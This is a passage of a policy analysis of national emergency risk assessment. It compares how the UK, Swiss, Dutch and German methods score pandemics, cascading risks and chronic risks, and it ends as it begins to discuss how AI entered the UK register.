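In principle, the current register avoids this mismatch because it scores the chance of the worst-case scenario itself. The Cabinet Office made the same distinction in 2019, explaining that its influenza scenario was like the 1918 pandemic and that milder pandemics were more likely than the figure it gave. UKHSA defines likelihood the same way.

The wording elsewhere is looser, and people have read the score both as the chance of the worst-case scenario and as the chance of any event of that kind. The UK Government's July 2026 progress report refers to the "likelihood of the risk occurring", which could mean any pandemic. ITPro's *Threat of cyber attacks to national security compared to that of chemical weapons* correctly describes the register's bands as chances of a worst-case scenario. GB News's *Pandemic odds top 25% as UKHSA flags respiratory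 infections as biggest threat* (Le Net, 2026) put the chance of an influenza or coronavirus pandemic within five years above 25%, without saying that the figure was for the worst case.

The pandemic figures give reason to doubt the official definition. A 3% yearly chance of any pandemic amounts to about 14% over five years, near the middle of the 5–25% band that the register gives its pandemic scenario. That may be a coincidence. But if the band describes an outbreak that would kill 840,000 people, such outbreaks should occur between once and nearly six times a century, and there have been none in the past century or so. The 1918 pandemic would have killed roughly 350,000 people in a population of today's size, and the Imperial College projection for COVID-19 with no countermeasures was about 510,000.

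Officials can defend the lower end of the band, a 5% chance over five years. They raised the likelihood in 2022, when they replaced the influenza scenario with a general pandemic scenario, according to the disease chapter released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024). A scenario that covers more diseases should be more likely. The UK Government's pandemic strategy also cites evidence that pandemics have become more likely over the past century. The epidemiologist Mark Woolhouse told Hallett that COVID-19 was possibly "quite far from the top" of the scale of potential pandemics, so the absence of a worse one may be partly luck. These arguments would have to be much stronger to support 25%, and stronger still to support a figure above 25% for UKHSA's influenza scenario, in which half the population falls ill.

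Someone has probably paired the chance of any pandemic with the impact of the worst one, but officials have published too little of their reasoning to settle the question. They could settle it by publishing, for each major risk, both the chance of any national emergency of that kind and the chance of one at least as bad as the scenario.

### Ranking by preparedness

On the Academy's proposed matrix of impact against preparedness, the risks at the top would be those that could do great harm and that the country is least ready for. Preparedness supplies something that likelihood and impact both leave out, which is how much difference more preparation would make. Likelihood still affects the answer, however. The benefit of a programme is roughly

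probability of the event × (harm if unprepared − harm if prepared).

Suppose two programmes cost £100 million each. One would save 5,000 lives in an emergency that has a 10% chance of happening in the next decade, and the other would save 50,000 lives in an emergency that has a 0.1% chance. The first would save 500 lives in expectation and the second 50. On a matrix of impact and preparedness, the second emergency could easily rank higher, because its harm and the gap in preparation are both larger.

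Preparedness is also hard to measure. Hallett records that in 2019 many people in the UK and abroad believed the UK was among the countries best prepared for a pandemic. For eleven years officials had written in the risk assessments that a SARS plan existed, but the government could not produce it. If they had ranked risks by preparedness in those years, emerging infectious disease might have ranked even lower than it did. A lead department has an interest in scoring its own plans well, so someone else would have to check them.

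In January 2025 the UK Government promised to pilot, by 2026, a method that considers preparedness instead of likelihood. The Royal Academy of Engineering welcomed this and offered its support. By July the government was setting up a group of academics and industry experts to advise on the pilot's method. The government now described the aim as considering the country's capabilities across a broader range of scenarios "alongside their impact", and did not mention likelihood.

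The UK government does not appear to have published any result by late 2026, and the preparedness pilot is not among the aims it listed in July 2026 for its review of the method. In December 2025 the government ran a different pilot to test how independent panels could scrutinise its plans for the most serious emergencies. It also set up a team to challenge its 2026 assessment of response capabilities.

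Those checks could provide the evidence a preparedness ranking needs, but the government has not published preparedness scores for individual risks. Its July 2026 register still uses a matrix of likelihood against impact.

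## Combined, cascading and long-term risks

Whether officials rank risks by likelihood or by preparedness, they score each emergency as though it happened alone. But emergencies can overlap, trigger one another, or do more damage because of problems that built up over decades. Hallett counted the neglect of these connections and of long-term risks among the five major flaws in the UK's method.

### Two emergencies at once, or one that causes others

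David Alexander, an expert witness on risk management, distinguished compound risks from cascading risks in his evidence to the Inquiry. In a compound risk, several emergencies worsen one another. If a river floods during a pandemic, people who lose their homes may have to crowd into shelters, where the disease spreads. In a cascading risk, one emergency sets off others, as when a national power failure cuts off water and communications. The Royal Academy of Engineering also describes a weaker link, in which one hazard makes another more likely without directly causing it.

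Scoring one scenario at a time misses the first kind of risk almost completely. Officials size each reserve for the worst single risk. In the earlier example, the 3,000 hospital beds are enough for the worst heatwave, which needs all of them, or the worst attack, which needs 1,000. If the attack comes during the heatwave, the country is 1,000 beds short.

Two rare emergencies hardly ever coincide if both are short, but a long emergency is much more likely to overlap with another. Suppose there are 50 other possible emergencies, all independent, each with a 2% chance of happening in any five years. The chance that at least one of them strikes is under 2% during a particular month, but about 33% during a two-year pandemic. In its 2026 guide, the UK Government expects a pandemic to increase demand on health and care services for several years, so planners should expect something else to go wrong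 in that time.

Cascades matter for a different reason. The first event makes the second more likely. Suppose two emergencies each have a 5% chance of happening and would each kill 1,000 people alone, but 5,000 together.

| Relation between the two emergencies | Chance of both | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Assessors ignore any connection | left out | 100 |
| Independent | 0.25% | 107.5 |
| The first usually triggers the second | 4% | 220 |

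The separate scores are the same in all three rows. When the emergencies are independent, ignoring the combination makes little difference, and the true figure is even closer to 100 because they might happen years apart. When one triggers the other, more than half of the expected deaths come from the combination.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a paper on civilisational risk, notes that expected losses can be added up whether or not the events are independent. But each loss has to include the effect of the other events on it. An estimate of deaths from a cyberattack leaves this out if it assumes that hospitals are otherwise running normally. The paper also separates harm that spreads from one event to another from harm that has a common cause, such as a storm that brings down power lines and floods a town. The distinction is useful because protecting the power lines would not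 keep the town from flooding.

Adding up risks can also overstate the total. The UK register lists loss of drinking water as a separate risk, but it is also a consequence of a national power failure. If the chance of losing water includes cases caused by a power failure, adding the two entries counts those cases twice.

### When the response does the damage

A government's response can also cause harm. Sir Mark Walport, the former chief scientific adviser, compared this to a cure with harmful side effects. Hallett describes how, in a pandemic, a government might restrict daily life to protect people, borrow heavily to support those who lose income, and then be unable to afford healthcare for people who need it. She says responding too slowly to a very dangerous disease could also cause social and economic collapse.

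The UK's GDP fell by 25% between February and April 2020, the largest fall on record. In April 2022 a new UK-wide board on pandemic capabilities attributed this "in part" to lockdown. Officials had scored the economic damage of a pandemic, but the board said the government's assessments still included no full risk assessment for lockdowns and similar measures, which it called a significant gap.

The UK's GDP was about £2.2 trillion in 2019, or £180 billion a month, so a 25% fall is worth about £45 billion a month. The register's top band for economic cost begins at £10 billion. Even if lockdown caused only a quarter of the fall, it would have reached that band within about a month. Scored as a separate risk, lockdown would have had the same economic score as the pandemic.

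The omission follows from the unmitigated scenario. Once officials assume that nobody acts, acting has no cost. What they needed to estimate was

total harm = harm the disease does despite the response + harm the response does.

The influenza scenario described only the harm if there was no response at all. It would also be unfair to blame lockdown for the whole 25%, since many people would have stayed at home anyway and a pandemic without restrictions would have kept millions of sick people from work. The cost of a lockdown is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it. That difference is hard to estimate, but easier to think about before an emergency than during one.

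Hallett divides the responsibility among three bodies. The Civil Contingencies Secretariat ran the process, and the health department wrote the scenarios without considering the possible knock-on effects of countermeasures. The Treasury had helped design the department's method for assessing economic impact and belonged to the group responsible for challenging the results, so it was well placed to ask what a lockdown would cost.

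The board recommended a supplementary assessment of how changes in people's behaviour would affect each sector, and a broader economic assessment that included restrictions. The government doesn't appear to have published either. There are smaller signs of change, such as the Risk Vulnerability Tool, which officials built to estimate how many people a given emergency would hit especially hard. In July 2025 the UK Government planned to add pandemics to it by the end of the year, with data on the households that lockdowns might harm. That would help to show who a lockdown would harm, but not whether its benefits would outweigh the harm.

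### Warnings from 2016 to 2023

From 2016, officials made some attempts to encourage thinking about domino effects, but the assessments remained essentially about single emergencies. In July 2019 Sir Patrick Vallance, then the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, wrote to Katharine Hammond, who ran the secretariat. He warned that many risks were interconnected and could amplify one another, and that the method did not capture this "sufficiently well". Hammond replied that it was something to explore.

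COVID-19 reached the UK six months later. A study begun in the summer of 2019 would hardly have changed any plans by then, so the letter matters more as evidence of how little three years of earlier attempts had achieved than as a missed chance to prepare.

The Royal Academy of Engineering raised the same problem in its 2021 review. According to Hallett, it noted that people in government saw comprehensive thinking about connected risks as "a key element that is missing from the current methodology". It recommended a study across departments to map the connections and the capabilities they would require. But the 2022 assessment did not appear to mention interconnected risks. Hallett welcomed a Cabinet Office pilot scheme and a commitment in the government's resilience framework of December 2022, but found no evidence of progress in the update a year later.

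The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, also said in its comments on the 2023 register that the government should explore compounding and cascading effects, such as an attack on a NATO member that coincides with another crisis.

### What officials have changed

Since 2023 officials have analysed linked risks, which seem to be separate from the register's eight "linked scenarios". It is hard to tell from outside how thoroughly they do this. Jarvis told MPs that this work is encouraged, but he did not describe a requirement, and the links that departments find go into a classified document.

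Officials have also been building a digital version of the assessment, the Risk and Insight Navigator, which lets users see risk information and analyse connections between risks. In July 2025 only Cabinet Office teams could use it, and the UK Government was testing access for the departments that own risks. The government's July 2026 account of progress in assessing risk doesn't mention the tool. Software like this should make it easier to trace how one department's risk could lead to another's, but someone still has to know about a link before entering it.

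The Cabinet Office says it has also mapped existing response plans for cascading impacts, to find and fill gaps, but a report by the UK's public spending watchdog gives some reason for caution. The National Audit Office's *The UK's resilience to severe space weather* (2026) found that the centre of government had an incomplete understanding of how sectors plan to respond to such an event, including whether they would use specific or generic plans, and that there had been little testing of the plans in exercises. A map of cascades would be useful for this kind of risk, because severe space weather, such as a solar storm, can disrupt satellites and power grids together.

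The power failure scenario is the best public example of improvement. Earlier editions used the 2019 outage in Argentina and Uruguay, which began when a wildfire took down crucial power lines, according to The Record. For 2026, officials added the 2025 outage in Spain and Portugal. The UK Government describes it as a cascading voltage surge, so it shows how a failure can spread inside a network.

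The scenario also includes the failure's effects on other services, which is a sensible way to handle a cascade. If the owner of the first risk traces the consequences far enough, a single scenario can include them and its impact score will reflect them. But Spain and Portugal had most of their power back within a day, so the outage is better evidence about the first hours of a failure than about the third day, when backup generators may be running out of fuel. Lessons from the outage also could not raise the impact score, which was already at the maximum of 5.

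The government relies on generic capabilities for emergencies that merely coincide. Jarvis told MPs that these would manage the common consequences of several events at once. In the 2026 guide, officials also advise infrastructure operators to consider how their plans would work if power and water failed together. Both measures are reasonable, but a generic capability large enough for the worst single emergency may still be too small for two at once.

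### Four thousand pairs

Hallett accepts that analysing the connections would be difficult and take a lot of resources. The difficulty is partly one of counting. If there are n risks, the number of pairs is

n × (n − 1) ÷ 2,

so 90 risks make 4,005 pairs. The exact count depends on which list officials use.

| Combination | Number |
|---|---|
| Pairs of the 87 standalone risks in 2026 | 3,741 |
| Pairs of all 95 entries in 2026 | 4,465 |
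| Pairs in the 2019 assessment, if it had 130 risks | 8,385 |
| Groups of three from the 87 standalone risks | 105,995 |

Even these figures are too low for cascades, because it matters which event causes the other. A power failure can stop the water supply, but a water failure is less likely to black out the country. Assessors therefore have to consider each pair in both directions, and for some pairs they also have to consider what happens if the two events coincide by chance.

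Checking all 4,005 pairs is manageable because most need only a quick look. An analyst who spent ten minutes on each would finish in about 18 weeks. If one pair in twenty then deserved a week of study, that would take one person roughly another four years, or a team of five less than a year. These estimates are invented, but they suggest that a first pass is feasible. A serious study of a single connection can take far longer. After an assessment of how the collapse of ecosystems abroad could threaten the UK, the UK Government commissioned a three-year research programme, partly to understand how such damage leads to security and prosperity risks.

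Officials do not appear to have published how they choose which pairs of acute risks to examine. The Royal Academy of Engineering suggested setting clear boundaries for any risk mapping and designing emergency exercises around the risks with the most connections. That would be better than leaving the choice to each department, though the number of connections is a poor guide to how much harm each one does.

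Analysts can also start from the systems that fail instead of the causes. In one of the Academy's case studies, a team working for the National Infrastructure Commission, which advised the government, modelled every single-point failure in the electricity and digital communications networks and traced how each would spread to water, rail and road, whatever its cause. This avoids comparing every hazard with every other, since a substation that stops working has much the same effect after a flood as after an attack. The weakness was that the team lacked records of which assets depended on which, and in most cases assumed that an asset was connected to others nearby.

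A shortcut for coinciding emergencies needs even less data. The government already assesses 23 response capabilities, and for each one planners could add together the demands of the two risks that would need it most. That means 23 sums instead of 4,000 comparisons. In many cases the second demand would be trivial, as with the 3,000 excess deaths that came second to influenza's 820,000 in 2019. Where the top two are close, as they might be for emergency shelter or generators, planners could use the sum to work out how far short a reserve would fall, though they might still decide not to pay for a larger one.

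### Poor health before the pandemic

Hallett calls the underlying health of the population the clearest example of a long-term risk that the pandemic exposed or aggravated. High levels of heart disease, diabetes, respiratory illness and obesity made people more likely to become seriously ill or die in the pandemic. Clare Bambra and Sir Michael Marmot, expert witnesses on health inequalities, told her that by 2020 health improvement had stalled, inequalities had widened, and the health of the poorest was declining.

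An invented example gives an idea of how much this could matter. Suppose a disease kills 1% of healthy people who catch it and 4% of those already in poor health. If a fifth of the population is in poor health, the overall fatality rate is

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 4% = 1.6%.

If the share in poor health rises to a quarter, the rate becomes

0.75 × 1% + 0.25 × 4% = 1.75%.

Among the 33.5 million people who fall ill in the register's pandemic scenario, that small rise means about 50,000 more deaths, even though the virus itself has not changed. Officials could not have found this effect with their own scenario because they kept its fatality rate fixed between editions.

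The 2019 influenza entry had only a short section on vulnerable groups, and before the pandemic planners mostly defined vulnerability by age and medical condition. A health department board had recognised in February 2018 that it needed to clarify who counted as vulnerable in a pandemic, but this led to too little action. In 2022 officials added guidance that asked departments to consider the groups that each risk would affect most. Hallett thought that the guidance was a positive step but that it dealt mainly with an emergency's direct effects. It mentioned the side effects of a response without explaining what they might be.

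In November 2025 the government issued new guidance on vulnerable people, and officials tested the Risk Vulnerability Tool in that year's national pandemic exercise. The tool should help them find the people who need protection in an emergency. It is less useful for answering Hallett's question of how much safer the country would be if fewer people were in poor health beforehand.

### The Chronic Risks Analysis

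When the UK government took chronic risks out of its main risk assessment in 2022, it had no published method for assessing them. The Cabinet Office explained in the 2023 register that they needed a separate process. That process produced the *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025, which covers 26 risks under seven themes. The risks include climate change, antimicrobial resistance, reliance on global supply chains and the effects of AI. The government has withheld one of the 26 assessments, on end-to-end encryption, while it reviews the subject.

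The method differs considerably from the register's. The Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science first gathered evidence on the current state of each risk and had experts inside and outside government challenge it. They then used existing government scenarios and workshops to explore how each risk might develop. Finally, they mapped which chronic and acute risks were most likely to interact, and used the results to write more demanding situations for policy makers to test their plans against.

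Officials gave up likelihood and impact scores because they judged them less effective for systemic, long-lasting risks. This makes sense for likelihood, since it is pointless to ask how likely climate change is to happen in the next five years when it is already happening. But without any scores, the 26 risks are an unranked list, which gives little help to a minister who can fund work on only three of them. Officials describe this edition as a snapshot and plan a new one before the end of the current Parliament.

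The analysis also advises organisations on how to choose combinations, which is the nearest thing to a published selection rule. It tells them to pick several chronic risks, perhaps at random so that the group finds unexpected connections, or the most troublesome ones if time is short. They then write short scenarios that combine these risks, keep the most challenging one, and trace its consequences for up to 20 years. Random choice is a reasonable way to get a group to question its assumptions, but it is a poor way to find the worst combination because 26 risks make 2,600 groups of three and a workshop might cover five.

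Poor population health has no entry of its own among the 26 risks, which is odd given that Hallett had singled out the nation's health a year earlier. The nearest entries are demographic change and the disproportionate impact of risks on vulnerable people. Pat McFadden, then the Cabinet Office minister, also wrote in the foreword that underinvestment in public services and a long failure to deal with inequality had undoubtedly worsened the impact of COVID-19.

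The most promising change connects the two assessments by requiring the owner of an acute risk to give evidence, at every update, of how chronic risks interact with it and make it worse. Owners are not required to identify linked acute risks. The new duty is manageable because each owner has 26 chronic risks to consider, although there are 2,262 combinations across all 87 standalone risks.

Some of the results are public. UKHSA named antimicrobial resistance as a key driver of how several health risks will affect the country over the next five years. The UK Government cites an Environment Agency estimate that 6.3 million properties in England are at risk of flooding, and that climate change could raise this to 8 million by 2050. In this case, a chronic risk would increase the number of properties exposed to an acute risk by 27%. An increase of that size in a risk's likelihood would not usually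 show on the matrix. It would raise a likelihood of 2% to about 2.5%, which is still in the 1% to 5% band, so an owner can do everything the duty requires without the risk moving to a different box.

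## How other governments build their scenarios

While UK officials review whether to write more than one scenario per risk, other governments have used different designs for years. Swiss officials write three versions of each hazard and score one of them. Dutch analysts can put several scenarios under one theme and give ranges for their scores. German officials have studied one or two hazards a year at length. In 2012 they chose a pandemic caused by a new coronavirus, a kind of scenario that the UK lacked.

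| Country | Scenarios per risk | Likelihood | Combining impacts | What sets the rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Usually one | Percentage band | Unpublished rule for seven scores | The reasonable worst case |
| Switzerland | Three | Expert estimate, or a plausibility index for attacks | Convert 12 kinds of damage to francs and add them | The middle scenario |
| Netherlands | Several per theme | Estimate with a range | Multi-criteria analysis | Each scenario has its own position |
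| Germany, 2012–16 | Usually one | How often the event happens, in years | 16 ratings listed separately | Officials leave priorities to politicians |

### Three Swiss scenarios, one of them scored

The Swiss Federal Office for Civil Protection updates its national risk analysis about every five years. Under its *National Risk Analysis Methodology* (2026), officials outline three scenarios for each hazard, of "significant", "major" and "extreme" intensity. The significant earthquake has a magnitude of about 5.5 and causes damage up to 25 kilometres away. The major one has a magnitude of 6.5 and causes damage up to 80 kilometres away, and the extreme one has a magnitude of 7.0 and causes damage up to 120 kilometres away. In the electricity shortage scenarios, supply falls by 15%, 30% or 40%.

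The FOCP recommends the significant scenarios to cantons and communes (the regional and local authorities) for their planning, since they would have to deal with such events. It considers the extreme scenarios barely conceivable in Switzerland. Officials describe only the major scenario in detail and estimate likelihood and damage only for that one, so the ranking leaves out the harm from smaller, more frequent events, as the UK's does.

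The FOCP argues that using the same intensity for every hazard makes the results comparable, but this helps less than it seems to because "major" has no numerical definition. An event qualifies if it meets several criteria, such as affecting several regions, overwhelming individual cantons or seriously damaging confidence in the state. Both a pandemic and a rockfall that closes an important transport route could meet them. As with "reasonable" in the UK, the people who write the scenario have to judge how bad it should be.

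Some Swiss scenarios include the government's response. In the major electricity shortage scenario, the authorities ban certain uses of power and restrict large consumers for 12 weeks, and there are no uncontrolled blackouts. The FOCP has also dropped attacks on trains carrying hazardous materials from the analysis, because it no longer considers them plausible given the measures now in place. That is sensible as long as the measures last, but if someone cut them to save money, the danger could return without officials seeing it in the analysis.

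### How Swiss experts estimate likelihood

For the 2025 edition, 265 experts from government, business and universities helped to update the scenarios and estimates, with six to 25 attending each workshop. They used the Delphi method, in which each expert writes down an estimate before hearing anyone else's, to avoid being drawn towards it. The group then discusses the differences, starting with the reasoning of those who gave the lowest and highest estimates, and the experts revise their numbers. If they still can't agree, the moderators take an average. For hazards with good data, such as earthquakes and heatwaves, the experts start from a model's estimate and adjust it if necessary.

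In the UK, the department responsible for a risk estimates its likelihood, and outside experts challenge the result. In Switzerland, outside experts help make the estimate, and the spread between their individual estimates is a useful measure of disagreement. Unfortunately, the FOCP does not release those individual estimates.

Switzerland also lets old estimates stand if the circumstances haven't changed and the responsible department still considers them appropriate. Officials then update them for changes in method and consult the relevant departments again. This saves work, but a similar practice in the UK left a toll of 200 deaths from SARS in the assessment after officials had switched the scenario to another disease. Switzerland's main protection against such errors is a final round of workshops in which experts compare estimates across all the hazards.

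Experts rate the plausibility of attacks instead of their probability. According to the office's public brochure, *Katastrophen und Notlagen Schweiz 2025*, they consider how strong an attacker's intent might be and how easy the attack would be to organise and carry out. The FOCP's *Risk matrix and hazard files* describes a separate matrix for the results, with a plausibility index on one axis and damage in francs on the other. Readers can't use the two matrices to decide whether a cyberattack is more likely than a flood. This is a real limitation, but declining to give a probability is arguably more honest than giving a percentage based on guesses about an attacker's intentions.

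### Putting a price on each kind of damage

Swiss experts estimate 12 kinds of damage, including deaths, supply disruptions, harm to ecosystems and loss of confidence in the government. The Federal Office for Civil Protection (FOCP) converts each into francs and adds them up. The price it puts on a unit of damage is roughly what society would pay to prevent it.

| Damage | Price in Swiss francs |
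|---|---|
| One death | 7.4 million |
| One life-threatening injury or illness | 500,000 |
| One person without an essential good or service for a day | 500 |
| One square kilometre of damaged ecosystem for a year | 330,000 |

If a million people lose an essential service for three days, the damage is

1,000,000 × 3 × 500 = 1.5 billion francs,

or about the same as 200 deaths. If officials had classed the service as merely "important", the FOCP would count only 1% of this, or 15 million francs. Many people would dispute one of these prices or classes, but they can find the number they object to and work out how the total would change.

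The prices also keep the Swiss scales consistent. The classes for deaths use 5 million francs per death at every boundary, so ten deaths correspond to 50 million francs and 10,000 deaths to 50 billion. The FOCP adds the other 2.4 million francs per death, for lost work and spending, directly to the total. In the UK register, by contrast, the amount of money equated with one death is ten times higher at the top of the impact scale than at the bottom. The Swiss method also avoids the problem with averaging scores, because it adds up amounts in francs instead.

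The method is weakest where damage has no natural unit. Experts put loss of confidence in the government into one of eight classes, and the FOCP assigns it the average monetary value of economic damage in the same class. Each class is worth about three times the one below. The top class is worth about 85 billion francs, the same as 17,000 deaths valued at 5 million francs each. A disagreement over whether the public would be very angry or extremely angry could therefore change the total by tens of billions of francs.

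### Dutch themes and ranges

The Netherlands compares threats using weighted criteria, whereas Switzerland uses prices. In 2007 the Dutch government approved a national security strategy that used multi-criteria analysis to classify threats (Wijnmalen and Pruyt, 2009, *National Risk Assessment in The Netherlands*). In this kind of analysis, assessors score each threat on several criteria and combine the scores, usually giving some criteria more weight than others.

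The weights can decide the ranking. Suppose threat X scores 4 for deaths and 1 for disruption, while threat Y scores 2 and 3. If deaths get 60% of the weight and disruption gets 40%, X scores 2.8 and Y scores 2.4. With those weights swapped, X scores 2.2 and Y scores 2.6. Pricing each harm in francs has the same effect as weighting it, but most people will find it easier to argue about what a day without electricity is worth than about whether disruption deserves 40% or 60%.

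Analysts can write several scenarios for a theme, such as infectious disease, and give each its own position with a range of uncertainty. The ranges can show a minister that the evidence doesn't settle which of two scenarios is worse. Suppose scenario A has a 1–4% chance and would kill 1,000 to 5,000 people, while scenario B has a 2–3% chance and would kill 2,000 to 3,000. Expected deaths are between 10 and 200 for A and between 40 and 90 for B, so neither clearly ranks higher. The minister may still have to choose between them, but single estimates would have hidden the uncertainty by ranking one above the other.

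In the Netherlands, a network of analysts known by its Dutch abbreviation, ANV, produces the national risk assessments, and outsiders can read much of the reasoning. ANV published an assessment every year until 2014, and then in 2016, 2019 and 2022, according to its *Dutch National Risk Assessment 2022* (2023). RIVM, the Dutch public health institute, hosts the method guidelines and thematic reports with detailed analysis of each threat's likelihood and impact. In the UK, comparable detail on pandemics became public only because an inquiry released it.

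### Germany's SARS scenario

In Germany the 16 states are responsible for disaster protection, and the federal government for protecting civilians in war. But the federal government also analyses emergencies that might require its help. A committee of ministries picks the hazards, and a group of federal agencies writes the scenarios, led by the one with the most expertise. Between 2012 and 2016 they produced six analyses, on a pandemic, floods from melting snow, a winter storm, a storm surge, a nuclear accident and a release of chemicals.

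German officials described their approach as a "reasonable worst case", using the English term. In *Bericht zur Risikoanalyse im Bevölkerungsschutz 2012* (2013), a federal government report to parliament, they acknowledged its main weakness, which is that the severity chosen for a scenario implicitly determines the result of the analysis.

The Robert Koch Institute, the national public health agency, led the work on the pandemic. Its scientists devised a hypothetical virus, Modi-SARS, which was almost identical to the SARS virus of 2003 except that people could infect others from the first sign of illness, rather than only after they had clear symptoms. Isolating patients therefore came too late to stop the spread.

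In the scenario, the virus passes from wild animals to people at markets in south-east Asia in February, and doctors take several weeks to realise how serious it is. Ten infected travellers bring it to Germany. One goes straight to work at a trade fair in a northern city, and another returns to university in the south after a semester in China. Each infected person infects three others on average. After ten patients have died, the authorities begin to quarantine contacts, close schools and cancel large events. These measures work from day 48 to day 408 and cut the average from 3 to 1.6, which slows the epidemic but does not end it.

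The virus then mutates, so people who have recovered can catch it again after about a year. There is no vaccine for three years.

| Wave | Days | People who fall ill | Ill at the peak | Ill at the peak with no measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1–411 | 29 million | 6 million | 19 million |
| Second | 412–692 | 23 million | 3 million | 6.5 million |
| Third | 693–1,052 | 26 million | 2.3 million | 3.3 million |

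About 10% of the sick die. Across the three waves that comes to at least 7.5 million deaths in a population of 80 million, not counting people who die because hospitals are full.

The UK's 2014 scenario for a new disease used the same virus and 10% fatality rate as the German one, but had 2,000 patients and 200 deaths. The German scenario had 37,500 times as many deaths. UK officials assumed that hospitals and contact tracers would stop the outbreak, while German officials assumed they would fail to. If either country had shown its ministers both scenarios, they would have seen how much the death toll depended on that assumption.

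German officials also included a response in their scenario and showed what would happen without it, as critics later asked the UK to do. The first wave would peak after about 170 days if nobody acted and after about 300 days with the measures. The report suggests using the extra 130 days to make and distribute protective equipment. An unmitigated scenario can't support this kind of planning. It is less clear why the measures would stop working on day 408, with two more waves to come, and the death toll also depends on that assumption.

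Officials judged that such a pandemic would happen once in 100 to 1,000 years, or with a chance of about 0.5% to 5% in any five years. Multiplying that chance by 7.5 million deaths gives 37,500 to about 370,000 expected deaths. The UK's current pandemic scenario, with 840,000 deaths and a 5–25% chance, gives 42,000 to 210,000. These ranges overlap even though one scenario has nine times as many deaths as the other. The overlap may be luck, but it shows why comparing worst cases is a poor way to compare the danger in two countries.

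### What Germany did with the scenario

Parliament received the report in January 2013, seven years before COVID-19. Officials had written that the analysis set no priorities and politicians would have to decide which risks to accept and what to do about the others. In 2020, members of the Left Party asked what had come of the report. The German government replied in July that parliament's interior committee had put it on the agenda three times in 2013 and dealt with it once, on 17 June.

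The government knew of no state that had gone on to evaluate the pandemic risk or taken measures because of the scenario. Asked whether it had stockpiled masks, medicines or disinfectant as a result, it named no stockpile and said health preparations were the states' job. It named only one concrete result, a 2017 law that drew on the scenario and other research and lets the agriculture ministry control food supplies in a crisis.

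The labour ministry had dropped out much earlier, after attending three committee meetings in 2012 and contributing nothing of substance, according to the Bundesregierung's *Beitrag des Bundesministeriums für Arbeit und Soziales bei der Ausarbeitung der Risikoanalyse* (2020). The ministry saw no use for the scenario in the wartime labour law it was responsible for. It accepted that such a pandemic would considerably affect the labour market, but trusted that it could adapt its existing programmes quickly, as it had in the 2008–09 financial crisis.

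Part of the problem was that the 2012 analysis contained no recommendations. According to the Bundesregierung's *Bericht zur Risikoanalyse im Bevölkerungsschutz 2017* (2019), officials began including them in new analyses in 2015 and only later added them to the older ones. For a pandemic, they advised authorities to prepare plans they could activate quickly, identify key workers and consider whether the country needed more hospital beds. The officials said none of the recommendations had any direct consequences for the federal budget.

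That report reached parliament in April 2019. By then officials had compared all six analyses and found that the pandemic scenario did the most damage on almost every count, apart from the environment. Nine months before COVID-19 reached Germany, the federal government and the states still had not completed the joint evaluation that was supposed to turn the findings into decisions.

On 28 January 2020 Jens Spahn, the health minister, said the danger to people in Germany remained low. Asked whether he had known about the Modi-SARS analysis, the government answered that it had been available to him as a member of parliament, as it was to the general public. When members of parliament asked why the analysis had apparently not reached makers of disinfectant, the government replied that it had been open to every industry group. Nobody was responsible for making sure that people read it.

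### Whether it was the right scenario

The German government defended itself in 2020 by saying that Modi-SARS differed substantially from the virus that causes COVID-19. Modi-SARS was indeed much deadlier. SAGE, the UK's scientific advisers, put the fatality rate of COVID-19 at about 1%. At that rate, the scenario's three waves would have killed about 780,000 people in Germany instead of 7.5 million. The real vaccine also took less than a year, compared with three years in the scenario.

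But the defence is weak on preparation. The scenario included shortages of masks, protective clothing, medicines and disinfectant, and hospitals with many times more patients than they could treat. A country would need to prepare for these whether the fatality rate was 1% or 10%. Officials had also noted that Germany had no guidelines on whom to treat first when a pandemic overwhelms hospitals, and recommended thinking about this before a crisis. Writing such guidelines would have cost very little. When asked in 2020 what it had done to prepare for such choices, the government described its efforts to avoid having to make them and mentioned no guidelines written beforehand.

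The size of the scenario may have discouraged action. No health ministry could build enough hospitals for six million people ill at once, and a planner who reads that demand will exceed capacity many times over may conclude that nothing would help. A milder second scenario, with perhaps a tenth of the patients, might have led to a shorter and more affordable list of things to buy. This is speculation, since the government, in its replies, attributed the inaction to the division of powers and not to the scenario's size.

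Germany had a pandemic plan from 2005, which federal ministries helped to revise in the years before COVID-19. Like the UK's plan, it was for influenza. The government said the plan's hygiene measures were the basis for the response in 2020.

In the 2019 report, officials treated the six scenarios as stress tests and asked which services none of them had pushed to the limit. Rescue and firefighting had not been tested at all. Drinking water had failed in several scenarios, but only locally and briefly, so it didn't count as tested for the country as a whole. Officials could then choose future hazards to fill those gaps. This method doesn't require ranking risks, and a government could use it to find what its existing scenarios leave out.

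### The missing evidence on which design works

It is hard to say how many countries use a single worst-case scenario for each hazard. In 2012, German officials called "worst case" the international term, and their scenarios, like the UK's, generally take that approach. Since 2015, European Union countries have had to send the European Commission a summary of their risk assessments every three years, and the Commission published an overview in 2017. According to the German government, the overview identifies the 11 hazards that countries assess most often, including pandemics, floods and terrorism. We can't tell from that list how many scenarios each country writes for each hazard.

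There is even less evidence that any of these designs left a country better prepared. The FOCP cites a scientific validation of its method, but a sound method for estimating damage does not guarantee that anyone will act on the estimates. Comparing national death tolls from COVID-19 wouldn't show whether the designs helped either, because the tolls also depend on when the virus arrived, how old the population was and how quickly the government acted.

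A better test would be whether a government bought, wrote or rehearsed anything because of a scenario. By that test, the UK's influenza scenario had more effect than Germany's coronavirus scenario. UK planners intended to hold antiviral drugs for half the population because half the population fell ill in the scenario, and they built a national exercise around that scenario. German officials came much closer to describing what happened in 2020, but the only result their government could name seven years later was a contribution to a law on food.

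## How AI risks entered the registers and how AI domains are ranked

European officials developed their scenarios for floods, outbreaks, power cuts and attacks, and the method fits AI less well. The UK government first included AI in its public register in 2023, according to Tech Monitor, and described the risks as "spanning chronic and acute". The reported examples were more harmful misinformation and a loss of economic competitiveness, neither of which is an emergency in the register's sense. Officials have since classed AI as a chronic risk that can also make acute risks worse.

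### AI as a chronic risk

The fullest public account is the AI entry in the *Chronic Risks Analysis* of July 2025. The UK government concentrated on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Officials list biased decisions, disinformation, fraud, child sexual abuse material, lost jobs and tax revenue, and rising energy use. In the short term, they expect that easier access to models, particularly open-source ones, could help less sophisticated attackers. In the longer term, they worry about an arms race between countries.

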